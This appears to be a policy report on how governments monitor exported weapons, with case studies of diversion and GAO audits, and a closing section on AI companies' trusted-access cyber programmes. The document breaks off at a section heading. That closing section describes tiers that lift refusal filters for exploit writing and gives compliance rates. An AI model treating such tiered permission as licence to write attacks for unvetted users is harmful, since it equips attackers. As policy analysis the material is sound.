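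Commerce carried out 310 firearms checks in 58 countries over the three years, equal to 1.6% of the applications it decided. Commerce may allow several end users on each licence, while the State Department allows only one, so the share of end users who received a visit could be lower than 1.6%. Commerce found 92% of the parties it checked to be reliable, compared with 73% for the State Department's firearms checks in fiscal 2017–19. The two departments were responsible for different goods in those periods, and GAO warns against comparing their results directly.

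### Coverage, consent and frequency

| Programme | What officials check | Source of consent | Frequency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Sentry, routine | Equipment seen during other work | Terms of sale | At least quarterly | No published share |
| Golden Sentry, enhanced | Serial numbers, storage and any seals | Terms of sale | Yearly | In principle, every listed weapon |
| Switzerland | Whether the weapons are still with the buyer | Right reserved at licensing | About five visits a year | No published share |
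| Germany | Small arms sold to certain governments | End-use certificate | At most a few countries a year | No published share |
| Commerce, firearms | A party to the export, at its premises | Company and host government | Selected cases | 1.6% of applications |

Enhanced monitoring has the best coverage because the United States applies it to a limited list of weapons and tries to count all of them. That makes sense for shoulder-fired missiles, since losing even one could be disastrous. Counting every ordinary rifle would be very expensive, so exporters visit a small number of buyers instead.

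Visits are so rare that most buyers can expect never to see an inspector. The threat of a visit will influence them only if a bad result, or a refusal to admit the inspector, has consequences for them. Commerce set a fixed penalty for refusal in 2022. By contrast, when Jordan refused to let Swiss inspectors see some of its weapons, it knew only that Switzerland would take the refusal into account the next time Jordan wanted to buy.

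## When have these checks missed diversion or misuse?

American embassy staff find many possible violations, but people outside the monitoring programmes were usually the first to report the best-known failures. These cases show which breaches inspectors can miss, but not how common diversion is.

### Jeeps outside the American embassy

Between 2013 and 2018 the United States gave Guatemala 220 jeeps for task forces of police, soldiers and customs officials assigned to stop drug trafficking near the borders. Guatemala signed agreements that let the Defense Department monitor the jeeps, and some of these agreements stated what the equipment was for.

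GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022) reports that on 31 August 2018 seven of the jeeps, with weapons mounted on them, circled the American embassy in Guatemala City and later parked in front of the headquarters of a United Nations-backed commission. The same day, President Jimmy Morales announced that he would not renew the mandate of the commission, which was reportedly investigating his campaign finances. The jeeps were supposed to be based in Zacapa, outside the capital. A Guatemalan official said their orders were to "protect different justice and security entities", but the Defense Department concluded that the Guatemalan government had sent them to intimidate embassy officials.

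If so, this was a purpose violation, since the task force still had every jeep. More reports followed. In October 2018 the press published a photograph of a jeep patrolling a university campus whose students had protested against Morales. In January 2019 jeeps twice appeared on patrol elsewhere in the capital. In October 2021 news outlets and social media accounts reported that a task force had used the jeeps against people protesting about a mine. American officials could not determine where or when the photographs were taken, so that allegation remains unproven.

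Golden Sentry did not cover the jeeps, because the United States had supplied them under a counter-narcotics law that does not require monitoring. The State Department decided that it therefore had no duty to investigate. The Defense Department replied that it only reports allegations and leaves investigations to the State Department. Neither opened a formal investigation. At first they recorded only one of the five allegations in their tracking documents, which made it harder to notice that the allegations repeatedly involved the same unit.

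Defence officials told GAO that they would have responded the same way if Golden Sentry had covered the jeeps, so a legal gap does not fully explain what happened. They also confirmed that the programme is not meant to check how partners use equipment. Embassy staff did check some of the jeeps in fiscal 2021, including at the unit involved in the earlier incidents.

Officials did some of the quarterly checks in the region without visiting a base. One official met the requirement by looking at a social media post that showed workers loading COVID-19 vaccines onto an American-supplied aircraft. Another did so by recording five helicopters flying over an Independence Day celebration.

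After the embassy incident, a member of Congress asked how the government would notice less obvious misuse. The two departments pointed to Golden Sentry. Four years later, defence officials told GAO auditors that misuse was more likely to come to light through the press or another outside report. In 2026 GAO still listed as open its recommendation to evaluate the programme. The Defense Department has at least fixed part of the legal gap. By June 2026 its handbook explained how to find the right investigators for equipment outside the programme.

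### Overdue counts in Ukraine

Ukraine is the case people most often cite as a failure of American monitoring, although nobody has shown that any large diversion happened there. Under enhanced monitoring, the first count of a weapon is normally due within 90 days of its arrival, with another count due each year after that. If American staff miss a deadline, the database marks the item as delinquent.

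In February 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion, the United States ordered most of its embassy staff out of Kyiv and suspended the counts. Over the next few months, the United States and its allies sent Ukraine thousands of sensitive weapons, including Javelin anti-tank and Stinger anti-aircraft missiles. In July, American staff began counting some shipments at logistics hubs in a neighbouring country, and by October they had resumed limited counts inside Ukraine.

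In June 2023, counts were overdue for weapons worth $1.005 billion, out of a total of $1.699 billion, according to the Defense Department Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (January 2024). In a sample of 303 weapons, American staff had counted 15 in Ukraine and 47 at the hubs, and the Ukrainian armed forces had counted 73. By April 2023, counts were overdue for 192 of the 303.

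An overdue count means only that nobody recorded the weapon by the deadline. It may be in a storeroom or at the front, a soldier may have fired it, or a criminal may have bought it. The DoD Inspector General said that determining whether diversion had occurred was beyond the scope of the evaluation. In this case, the United States had often failed to follow its own rules, for understandable reasons. A missed count does not by itself violate the rules on purpose, transfer or security.

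Much of the backlog cleared because Ukraine began doing its own inventories. Under the December 2022 rule for hostile areas, its forces agreed to report their stocks every quarter, or twice a year for night-vision devices, and to report losses within four days. The DoD Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found that the overdue share fell from 60% in June 2023 to 12% in May 2024. Over the same period, the total value of the weapons grew to $2.61 billion.

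That improvement in the records doesn't mean that anyone found the missing weapons. When Ukraine reported a missile as fired, lost or destroyed, American staff marked it as inactive and took it off the overdue list. Many of the missiles that arrived in 2022 had never appeared in any count. The evaluators judged that Ukrainian soldiers had probably fired many of them when the army was not recording serial numbers. This is very plausible given the fighting that year, but a missile that someone sold in 2022 would have left the same gap in the records.

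Ukraine's reports also contained errors. Its forces listed 421 weapons as lost, destroyed or fired, and later listed them as on hand. These look like honest mistakes, since the Ukrainians found them in their own later counts. But a false entry of this kind could also hide a theft, because nobody looks for a missile recorded as destroyed.

A supplier can guard against false loss reports by reading them quickly and asking questions. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Accountability of Lost or Destroyed Defense Articles* (2024) found that final reports took 301 days on average, among those that gave the date of the loss. This was about ten times the limit in the department's manual. Ukraine had reported losses worth $62.2 million by November 2023, but American personnel did not consistently review the reports for signs of a violation. The Inspector General recommended such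 reviews. The US European Command, which oversees the monitoring staff, disagreed, saying that this would change the programme and need approval from the Defense Security Cooperation Agency.

The records were also incomplete for American-made weapons that Ukraine received from other countries with the State Department's permission. The database had no inventory data for 30% of these, partly because the State Department did not always tell the staff responsible that it had approved a transfer. Some of the weapons were not in Ukraine's database at all, so they could not be counted as overdue. The 12% figure therefore probably understates how much was unaccounted for.

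The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2026) reported that by mid-2026 the Defense Department had found no credible evidence of illicit diversion or misuse of American weapons in Ukraine. All the losses Ukraine reported had happened in combat, and the department does not count battlefield capture as diversion. That seems reasonable, because although a Russian soldier with a captured Javelin is not an approved user, Ukraine did not hand it over.

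American monitors cannot go close to the front lines, so they rely on Ukrainian partners to report what happens there. But many journalists work in Ukraine, and Russia has a strong incentive to publicise any black market in American missiles. After more than four years of war, large-scale smuggling of the most sensitive weapons would probably have left some public trace, though small thefts might not have.

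### Swiss grenades in Syria

Switzerland rewrote its non-re-export declaration in 2012 because grenades sent to the United Arab Emirates had been lost. Ruag, a state-owned Swiss arms maker, supplied the grenades, and a senior Emirati official signed the declaration, according to TagesWoche's *Swiss freeze arms exports to Arab Emirates*. Switzerland did not yet reserve the right to inspect weapons after delivery, so for years it could rely only on the signature.

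At the end of June 2012 a reporter travelling with Syrian rebels photographed a Swiss-made grenade in Marea, a town north of Aleppo, and the newspaper SonntagsZeitung published the picture on 1 July. Within days, officials had linked the grenade to a 2003 shipment to the Emirates. At that point the Swiss government still said it had no evidence that Swiss grenades had reached Syria (SECO, *Federal Council acknowledges inquiries concerning Swiss hand grenades allegedly used in Syria*, 2012), but it suspended export permits for the Emirates.

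By September, a joint Swiss and Emirati investigation had traced most of the route. According to the Swiss government's *Swiss hand grenades in Syria*, the Emirates had given some of the grenades to Jordan in 2004 to support its fight against terrorism, and from there they reached Syria. The gift was a transfer violation, at least as the Swiss understood the promise. How the grenades left Jordan is less clear. They may have been stolen, which would be a security failure, or somebody may have sold them or given them away.

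Eight years passed between the gift and the photograph. An inspector who counted the Emirati stock in 2005 would have found grenades missing, but an official could have said that soldiers had used them in training.

Switzerland had learned of such a problem from the press before. A SECO spokeswoman recalled in The Local's *Swiss grenades found in Syria* (2012) that a journalist covering the war in Libya had found crates of Swiss munitions there in 2011.

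### German rifles in four Mexican states

Between 2006 and 2009 Heckler & Koch, a German gunmaker, sold G36 assault rifles to Mexico's defence ministry, which distributed them to police forces. Because of human rights concerns, the German government did not want the rifles to go to Chiapas, Chihuahua, Guerrero or Jalisco. The company therefore submitted end-user certificates that named other Mexican states.

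More than 4,000 of the rifles went to the four excluded states anyway. Police in Iguala, a city in Guerrero, had some of them in September 2014, when 43 students disappeared after police attacked their buses. German prosecutors were already investigating, because the peace campaigner Jürgen Grässlin had filed a criminal complaint in 2010. Germany did not carry out its own inspections at the time and relied on the documents.

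In the terms used here, this was a transfer violation, because police forces that Germany had not approved received the rifles. But the seller's employees shared the blame with the Mexican buyer. In 2019 a Stuttgart court convicted two former Heckler & Koch employees of using false certificates to obtain the export licences. Checks on the buyer will not catch this kind of fraud if the government relies on the seller for accurate information. Asking the Mexican ministry to confirm the certificates might not have helped either, since its officials had issued them.

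The courts also held that the end-user certificates had not become part of the export licences, so a rifle's arrival in the wrong state did not make its export unlicensed. The crime was obtaining the licence by deception. Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld this reasoning in 2021. It added that the law on war weapons, unlike the general law on foreign trade, had no rule treating a licence obtained by deception as no licence.

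Breaking a signed promise about where the weapons will go may have little legal effect on the sale. An exporter could avoid this by writing the permitted users and places into the licence itself.

### Coalition weapons in Yemen

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates led a coalition that entered Yemen's civil war in 2015. Both had bought large amounts of American equipment and had promised not to transfer it to outsiders without permission. In February 2019 CNN reported that they had passed American-made weapons, including armoured vehicles and anti-tank missiles, to militias in Yemen, some of them linked to al-Qaeda. Some of the vehicles had also reached the Houthi rebels, whom the coalition was fighting. Amnesty International published similar findings about Emirati-backed militias.

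American inspectors were badly placed to notice because they normally work from the embassy in the country that bought the weapons. These weapons had gone to a war in another country, where the United States had closed its embassy in 2015. Journalists and human rights researchers found them by filming vehicles on the street and studying footage the militias had posted.

If the reports were right, these were transfer violations. An Emirati official denied any breach, arguing that one of the militias fought under the Emirates' direct supervision, so the equipment was still in the coalition's possession. The argument has some basis, because American law lets a buyer share equipment with its own "agents". But if supervision alone made a militia an agent, a buyer could arm almost any group it was fighting alongside, and the promise not to transfer would mean very little. The argument also would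 not excuse the vehicles that ended up with the Houthis.

### AI chips sent on to China

Advanced chips are probably the AI industry's closest equivalent to exported weapons, because the seller doesn't see what happens to them after delivery. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most capable ones to China, and smugglers have evaded the rule by lying about the end user.

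The owner of Hao Global, a small Texas company, pleaded guilty to smuggling in 2025. Prosecutors said the company had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false paperwork about the goods and their recipients. The buyer named on the forms was a cover from the start, rather than an approved end user who later broke a promise, so the time to stop the scheme was during vetting.

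A second case concerns checks after delivery. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with diverting servers that contained restricted chips. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers and sent many of them on to China. The defendants allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers in place of the real ones to pass inspections. These are still allegations, but if they are true, the scheme was a transfer violation designed to fool inspectors who count servers.

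A serial number on a label is weak evidence because someone can move the label to another box. An inspector would get stronger evidence by switching the machine on and authenticating the chip itself, but this takes more time and technical skill than reading a label.

### Why inspectors missed them

Lack of access is the most obvious cause, and war restricts access further just when weapons are moving fastest. The United States had the same trouble in Israel, a close ally with a well-organised army, as it had in Ukraine. A Pentagon audit completed in December 2025 found that it had struggled to keep full account of its most sensitive weapons in Israel during the first year of the Gaza war, The Jerusalem Post reported. The auditors blamed staff shortages and changed conditions in Israel, and warned that enemies in the region could acquire the weapons, according to Defense News' *Over 13 billion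 in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025). As in Ukraine, they did not find that any weapon had gone missing.

Inspectors have also missed things in peacetime because their own lists were wrong. GAO found that American staff in El Salvador had monitored 35 sensitive items over five years and ignored another 268 because they wrongly believed that the stricter rules did not apply to those items. For years, supervisors judged the staff's performance against this incorrect list.

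When access is poor, the supplier has to trust what the partner reports. This works tolerably well if the partner wants to keep good records and the supplier compares them with its own. In Ukraine, American staff found many of the errors this way. Self-reporting works badly if the partner has something to hide, as Guatemala's government seems to have had when it gave its written explanation for the jeeps.

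Better access would not have solved the problem in Guatemala, because the jeeps were misused and none were missing. To detect that equipment was used for an unapproved purpose, somebody has to observe the use or find a record of it, and arms exporters can rarely do either.

Journalists go where the news is, so they are much more likely to report a diverted grenade in a famous war than one in a quiet province. They also tend to arrive late, and someone in government has to follow up what they publish. In 2018 the Miami Herald reported that Honduran military police had used American-made rifles to injure and kill civilians. Neither the State Department nor the Defense Department investigated. When GAO asked why, State Department officials said it was unclear whether the rifles came from a commercial sale or a Defense Department programme. The Defense Department had supplied rifles of that type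 to Honduras, but did not answer GAO's questions about whether it had looked into the report.

### Diversion that never happened

People who run these programmes can fairly argue that a list of failures leaves out the diversions their checks deterred. When an official decides against selling a missile because American inspectors will count the stock, the decision leaves no trace, so critics will always have more examples than defenders.

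In its response to GAO, the Defense Department said that it also relies on partners' assurances and on their "strong self-interest" in staying eligible to buy more weapons, and that most problems come from honest misunderstandings about when to ask permission. The argument has some merit, since a government that depends on American spare parts has a lot to lose from selling a few missiles. It is weaker for purpose violations, which the government itself may have ordered because it values the result more than the next shipment.

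Guatemala provides at best suggestive evidence that a real penalty deters misuse when a complaint does not. The Defense Department raised the embassy incident with the defence minister in September 2018, and three more allegations followed by the end of January. In February 2019 the department stopped giving the task forces equipment and training. GAO's account includes only one allegation after that, which came more than two years later and was inconclusive. However, Morales's departure from office in January 2020 may also explain the drop, and the departments' records were so poor that they may have missed other incidents.

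Ukraine is the best example for defenders of these checks. The Intercept's *The State Department Isn't Telling Congress*, though very critical of American monitoring elsewhere, cites it as proof that the government plugs more leaks when it sets up tracking systems. The inspector general's reports show only that more staff, barcode scanners and quarterly reports produced much better records. Better records should make theft riskier, because a missing missile is now noticed within months, but there is no way to tell from them whether anyone was deterred.

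Defenders of these checks could strengthen their case by choosing some inspections at random, giving little warning, and publishing the results. Current results come mostly from suspicious cases or from visits announced weeks ahead. A random sample would give a rough rate of missing weapons. A low rate would not prove that the inspections caused it, because the buyers might be honest anyway, but it would be better evidence than the absence of a scandal.

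## What happens when a violation is found?

If the President or Congress finds that a foreign government has committed a "substantial violation" of its promises about American arms, Section 3 of the Arms Export Control Act bars that government from new sales and credit, and from receiving weapons it has already ordered. A violation can be substantial because of the quantity of arms or the gravity of the consequences. The penalty does not cover weapons already delivered, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Modifying or Ending Sales of U.S.-Origin Defense Articles* (2020), the United States has no legal authority to compel a buyer to return them.

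### The statutory penalty and its substitutes

Neither the President nor Congress made such a finding from 1976, when Congress rewrote the law, until at least 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. Even after a finding, the President can let cash sales and deliveries continue by certifying that stopping them would significantly harm American security. Congress can block this waiver by passing a joint resolution against the buyer, but the President can veto the resolution. A barred country becomes eligible again once the President determines that the violation has stopped and accepts the country's assurances that it won't recur.

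Presidents have preferred to suspend some deliveries or new orders, which they can do without deciding whether anyone broke an agreement. The Congressional Research Service describes four such cases.

| Buyer | Suspected misuse | What the United States withheld | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Intervention in East Timor, December 1975 | New orders, but not deliveries under way | Until July 1976 |
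| Israel | Air raid on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, June 1981 | 16 fighter jets | About ten weeks |
| Argentina | Occupation of the Falkland Islands, April 1982 | Deliveries agreed before October 1978 | Under five months |
| Israel | Use of cluster bombs in Lebanon, 1982 | New exports of cluster bombs | Over six years |

The longest suspension covered only one type of weapon, and Israel received all 16 jets that summer. In 1978 and 1979 the Carter administration told Congress that Israel "may" have violated its agreement in Lebanon, but it withheld no arms.

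Congress imposed a broader penalty, an arms embargo, on Turkey for using American equipment in its July 1974 intervention in Cyprus. President Ford twice delayed the embargo with waivers, and it took lasting effect in February 1975. Congress partly lifted it that October, and President Carter ended it in September 1978.

The government can punish private exporters more easily than it can punish allies. It can fine a company up to $1,271,078 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, for each violation of the State Department's arms rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Export Controls and Sanctions Regulatory Agencies Increase Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025). The same limits apply in 2026, as Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* explains. Officials can match a fine to the offence, but if they find that an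 ally has committed a substantial violation, they must either cut off the ally or publicly waive the penalty. This gives them a reason to call the violation less than substantial.

### 158 incidents on file

In practice, the State Department decides whether a partner has broken its promises. In a September 2025 audit, GAO examined how the department had handled possible violations between January 2019 and February 2025. GAO analysed a database of incidents involving government-to-government transfers, kept by DSCA, the agency that runs Golden Sentry. It also studied 12 incidents more closely, interviewed embassy staff in 10 of the 12 countries concerned, and visited five countries. GAO chose the 12 to illustrate different kinds of cases, so the results can't be generalised to the other incidents.

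The database listed 158 incidents in February 2025.

| What the database showed about the State Department's investigation | Open | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some information on status or findings | 20 | 62 | 82 |
| No information on status or findings | 33 | 43 | 76 |
| Total | 53 | 105 | 158 |

Of the 105 closed cases, 62 had some information in the database, but 30 of those had no clear finding, such as whether a violation had occurred. The database therefore showed the outcome of only 32 closed cases. The State Department had known about 23 of the 53 open cases for more than three years.

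State Department officials told the auditors that they look into every incident but do not document their findings for most, so an empty entry does not prove that nobody investigated. In some cases, though, they had clearly done little. In 2022 the department learned that an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile whose serial number was in the database. The case was closed in 2024, but the official responsible said he had not investigated it. Another official did not remember a 2020 report that a terrorist organisation had received an American military vehicle, and that case was still open five years later.

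While the 12 selected incidents were under investigation, American officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the partners involved. Those sales were not necessarily wrong. The State Department decided that one incident was not a violation because the sales agreement had not clearly limited how the buyer could use the aircraft involved. Other incidents may have been minor, and a few large customers may account for most of the money.

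The missing records are more troubling because embassy staff must assess, before a sale, whether the buyer will use the weapons as intended and can protect sensitive technology. For 10 of the 12 incidents, the State Department could not give the auditors any documentation of findings or actions, so embassy staff may not have known about them either. In a separate case, the department had not determined by February 2025 whether a partner had tampered with an American weapon in November 2023. Meanwhile, the government was considering giving that partner more weapons like it.

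### Three reports to Congress

The State Department must tell Congress promptly when it receives information that a substantial violation "may have occurred", and immediately when a partner has made an unauthorised transfer of any size. Officials told GAO that they usually consider reporting to Congress only after confirming a violation, which is later than the law requires for possible substantial violations.

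The department reported three violations during the period GAO studied. One was a security violation, apparently the case of the fighter jets at unapproved bases, and officials briefed Congress on it informally. The other two were the incidents in which a hostile group operated American vehicles, and both led to formal written reports. The department took 30 weeks to determine that the second of these incidents was a violation and report it. It judged all three violations to be "nonsubstantial", so the penalty in Section 3 did not apply.

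However, after one transfer violation, the State Department paused security assistance to the partner and redirected millions of dollars it had planned to spend there. From GAO's description, this seems to be one of the two vehicle cases. GAO does not name the country or describe what the partner did afterwards, so it is unclear whether the pause worked. The case does show that the department can penalise a partner without using Section 3.

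The Intercept's coverage centred on the contrast between the three reports and the more than 150 incidents. The law doesn't require a report about every minor problem, such as a broken lock, and some incidents were not violations at all. A better reason for concern is that the department could not show that it had assessed most of the others against the legal criteria. It also could not confirm whether it had told Congress about five apparently unauthorised transfers in the database.

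### Why cases stall

The Defense Department's manual requires embassy military staff to report every potential violation immediately. State Department officials want to hear about only some of them, but have never written down which. When GAO asked about security lapses at storage sites, one official wanted all of them reported, while another thought embassy staff could handle something like a hole in a fence themselves.

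Embassy staff therefore use their own judgement. In four countries, they said they might first work with the partner to fix a problem such as a missing lock, which seems sensible. Less reassuringly, a Defense Department official said staff might not report poorly secured night-vision devices, for example, because they feared disrupting relations with the partner. Reports can also be slow. The State Department learned of 17 incidents more than a month after DSCA did, and of one more than a year after someone first identified it.

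Once a report arrives, the State Department has no required steps or deadlines for handling it, and officials design a new approach for each case. This can work, as it did after officials learned in January 2023 that a partner had moved military vehicles between units of its own government. They questioned the embassy, read the agreements and consulted lawyers, and by March they had decided that the transfer needed correcting but was not a violation. But officials are not required to handle the next case as carefully.

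The department's manual does not assign these investigations to any office. The Office of Regional Security and Arms Transfers has handled them since about 2019, but in July 2024 the manual still made a different office responsible for reports to Congress. A later revision removed that provision without naming a replacement. One of the three case files contained a 1993 memorandum on how to bring such cases to senior officials, but the staff GAO interviewed had never heard of it. To answer GAO's questions, they had to search old emails, which could be lost when a colleague leaves.

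The State Department also did not consistently tell embassies what it had concluded. Staff at one embassy heard nothing and assumed the incidents they had reported were not violations.

Officials said other duties had left them little time to write guidance. But in 2023 the department introduced a procedure for a related problem, reports that a foreign force had harmed civilians with American weapons. The procedure assigns responsibility and sets out three stages, from analysing the incident to deciding on a response.

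GAO made six recommendations. It asked the State Department to define which incidents embassies should report and how soon, set steps and deadlines for investigations, and assign responsibility for them in its manual. It also asked the department to record its findings, share them with the Defense Department and embassies, and establish how to decide whether Congress must be told. The department agreed to all six, but GAO still lists them as open, and the department has mostly promised future guidance.

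On 1 September 2026, GAO's acting head wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio about recommendations the State Department had not yet implemented. The letter, *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), gave high priority to recording the findings of investigations and deciding when to inform Congress. GAO cannot force a department to act, but the State Department has usually followed its advice eventually. It had implemented 84% of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier.

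### When does a penalty deter?

The strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, worked on this problem during the Cold War. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. For a partner that has received arms, the condition can be written as a simple inequality:

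**chance of detection × chance of a penalty once detected × loss from the penalty > gain from the violation**

Suppose a government could gain $30 million by secretly passing some American missiles to a neighbour. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Situation | Chance of detection | Chance of a penalty once detected | Loss if penalised | Expected loss | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
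| Starting point | 20% | 5% | $500 million | $5 million | No |
| Perfect detection | 100% | 5% | $500 million | $25 million | No |
| More frequent penalties | 20% | 50% | $500 million | $50 million | Yes |
| Smaller, more frequent penalties | 20% | 80% | $200 million | $32 million | Yes |

In the starting case, the government expects to gain $30 million and lose $5 million, so it passes the missiles on. Perfect detection would take an enormous inspection effort and still not deter it, because 19 out of 20 detected violations go unpunished. Making penalties ten times as likely would deter it without any extra inspections. A smaller penalty also works if it follows nearly every detected violation, which is a good argument for promptly pausing some deliveries instead of threatening a total cutoff that nobody expects.

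The size of the penalty also matters because a partner that gets caught and only has to retrieve the rifles it lent out is hardly worse off than one that obeyed. Iklé made this point about responses that only restore the earlier military balance. *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his summary of the cheater's view: "heads you lose, tails we're even".

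GAO's figures can't be used in the inequality. Dividing three reports by 158 incidents does not give the chance of a penalty, because many of the incidents may not have been violations and a report to Congress is not itself a penalty. Deterrence also depends on what the partner believes the chances are. A partner that has seen sales continue during an investigation will probably expect the same next time, and a penalty that a supplier keeps secret will not deter anyone else.

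The inequality also assumes that somebody weighs gains against losses, which is plausible for a secret sale of missiles but much less so for a badly locked storeroom. Embarrassment may deter some partners even when no formal penalty follows. Detection is useful even when it doesn't deter violations, since a supplier that learns of a weak lock can have it replaced.

An AI company that hosts its model may be able to detect some misuse far more often than an arms inspector could. But if it rarely suspends or restricts the partners it catches, better logs will do little to deter a partner that stands to gain from misuse.

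### The seller's conflict of interest

Before a violation, a seller wants its customers to believe that it will punish them. Afterwards, the weapons are gone, and a seller that punishes the customer may lose orders. A government may also lose a military base or a vote at the United Nations. According to Roberts, Iklé expected this reluctance and warned that an injured country might not want to risk more promising long-term policies over an "accomplished evasion". Keeping an investigation open is therefore convenient, because the seller can go on selling without accusing or clearing the customer.

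The United States supplied a record $117.9 billion in arms and related services to foreign partners in fiscal 2024. The State Department office that investigates violations of government-to-government agreements also oversees those sales. GAO found missing procedures and competing duties, which could explain most of the delays, and did not find that officials had suppressed cases to protect sales. But an office with too little time for both jobs is likely to neglect investigations, because they create trouble with customers.

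The executive order *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* of 6 February 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) directs the State, Defense and Commerce departments to draw up a catalogue of weapons that allies should be encouraged to buy, and to identify promising sales. It also orders a plan to reduce the "onerous" process by which buyers get permission to pass arms on. The same departments must set up a group to coordinate end-use monitoring, share information better and reduce the risk of diversion.

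That group could fix some of the communication failures GAO found. But the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Establishes the America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026) presents the changes to enhanced monitoring as a way to cut delays and "cumbersome bureaucracy". The Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities* says the order mostly implies lighter regulation. John Lindsay-Poland, who coordinates the campaign group Stop US Arms to Mexico, argued in an interview with The Intercept about the GAO audit that a government that prioritizes selling weapons will treat the harm they do as secondary.

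Sellers also have good reasons for restraint. Cutting off an ally in the middle of a war because of a missing lock would be disproportionate. A customer that loses one supplier may also turn to another that asks for fewer promises, which leaves the first supplier with less influence over the customer's behavior. These reasons justify a measured response to minor violations, but they don't justify leaving a report about a terrorist group's vehicle unexamined for five years.

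Wealthy customers are probably the hardest to punish. In the one case where GAO describes a financial penalty, the State Department withheld American aid, which saved the United States money. Cancelling a rich ally's order would instead cost American manufacturers revenue. An AI company also risks losing revenue if it penalizes a large client it suspects of a violation, though it can restrict one feature for a week far more easily than a government can cancel an order for fighter jets.

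One remedy is to let someone other than the seller decide how to respond to a violation. Reports to Congress partly serve this purpose, and Congress sometimes punishes a buyer against the President's wishes, as it did with the Turkish embargo. But Congress can't act on violations it never hears about, and it too is often reluctant to act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales*, Congress has never blocked a proposed sale through the resolution of disapproval that the law provides.

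A seller can also commit in advance to how it will respond to a violation, as the Commerce Department did when it set 60-day deadlines for governments that obstruct its checks. A fixed penalty is harder to negotiate away, and customers know what to expect. But partners now report some possible violations themselves, and they would have little reason to do so if every report automatically meant losing a delivery. A lighter penalty for violations that a partner reports promptly would preserve some of the incentive to report.

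## How do AI companies vet and bind trusted partners?

In the early 2020s, researchers began to argue that AI developers should keep their model weights private and let people use the models only through interfaces the developers control. They called this structured access. It was mainly a way to prevent misuse, but it also let developers set different terms for different users.

A later proposal for cybersecurity, called differential access, added the aim of giving defenders a lead over attackers. A developer following it promotes its low-risk tools widely, manages access to riskier ones, and by default denies the most dangerous to all but a few defenders. The developer chooses those defenders by how much other people's security depends on them and whether they can use the model safely. These criteria often conflict. For example, many people depend on a hospital's security, but the hospital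 may have only one overworked security officer. A large software company can protect the model but needs less help.

Before its current programmes existed, Anthropic manually vetted some users and exempted them from its filters. It first checked whether the organisation was legitimate, complied with company policies and had good information security. In 2026 both companies built formal programmes with application forms and tiers.

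### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how the levels of access differed in May. If a user asks for a working demonstration of a published software flaw, the standard model refuses, but an approved user gets the code. If the user then asks to run the attack against a live website, ordinary approval is not enough. Only GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which OpenAI was previewing with defenders of critical infrastructure, complies.

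Since August, OpenAI's Daybreak has had two tiers. Blue reduces refusals on many of OpenAI's general models for defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking that a patch works. Red adds the specialised cyber models, for authorised penetration testing and for writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). OpenAI reduces refusals on its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, only for Red. Red organisations still need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Individuals can apply only for Blue.

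The gap between the tiers is very large. OpenAI tested how often its models would respond to requests for advanced cyber work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference here because it removes the filters around the model but not the model's trained tendency to refuse. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less.

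These figures measure willingness to comply more than skill, because OpenAI designed the test around the kind of request that its standard models refuse. On another OpenAI test, which scored models on finding flaws and writing them up, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber. GPT-5.6-Cyber is better at some tasks, such as turning known flaws into working exploits, but much of what a Red partner receives is permission to make requests that the standard models would refuse.

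### The conditions of Daybreak

An individual applicant must be at least 18, have a paid plan and verify their identity. Members must have a physical security key, which a passkey stored in software cannot replace, and must give up passwords and login codes sent by email or text. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to comply.

In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI asks organisations to describe their security work, say which OpenAI account they expect to use, and state whether they are a government body or work for one. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen other people's security. A large contract does not guarantee approval.

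OpenAI's approval covers only the named workspace or software project. Reduced refusals stay off until the organisation's administrator turns them on for particular employees or projects. The organisation therefore decides who inside it gets the tool, much as an army decides which soldiers carry imported rifles.

Requests that a customer's software sends to GPT-6 Cyber must also come from an allowlist of internet addresses approved in advance. If a criminal steals the software's access key and uses it from another address, the request should fail. The allowlist won't stop misuse by an employee at the office or an intruder already inside the company's network.

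A consulting firm that tests a client's systems with permission is not allowed to let the client use Daybreak. OpenAI bans resale, embedding the model in a product, and proxying, which means passing outsiders' requests through an approved account. It directs firms that want to build products for customers to a separate partner programme.

### Project Glasswing and the Mythos models

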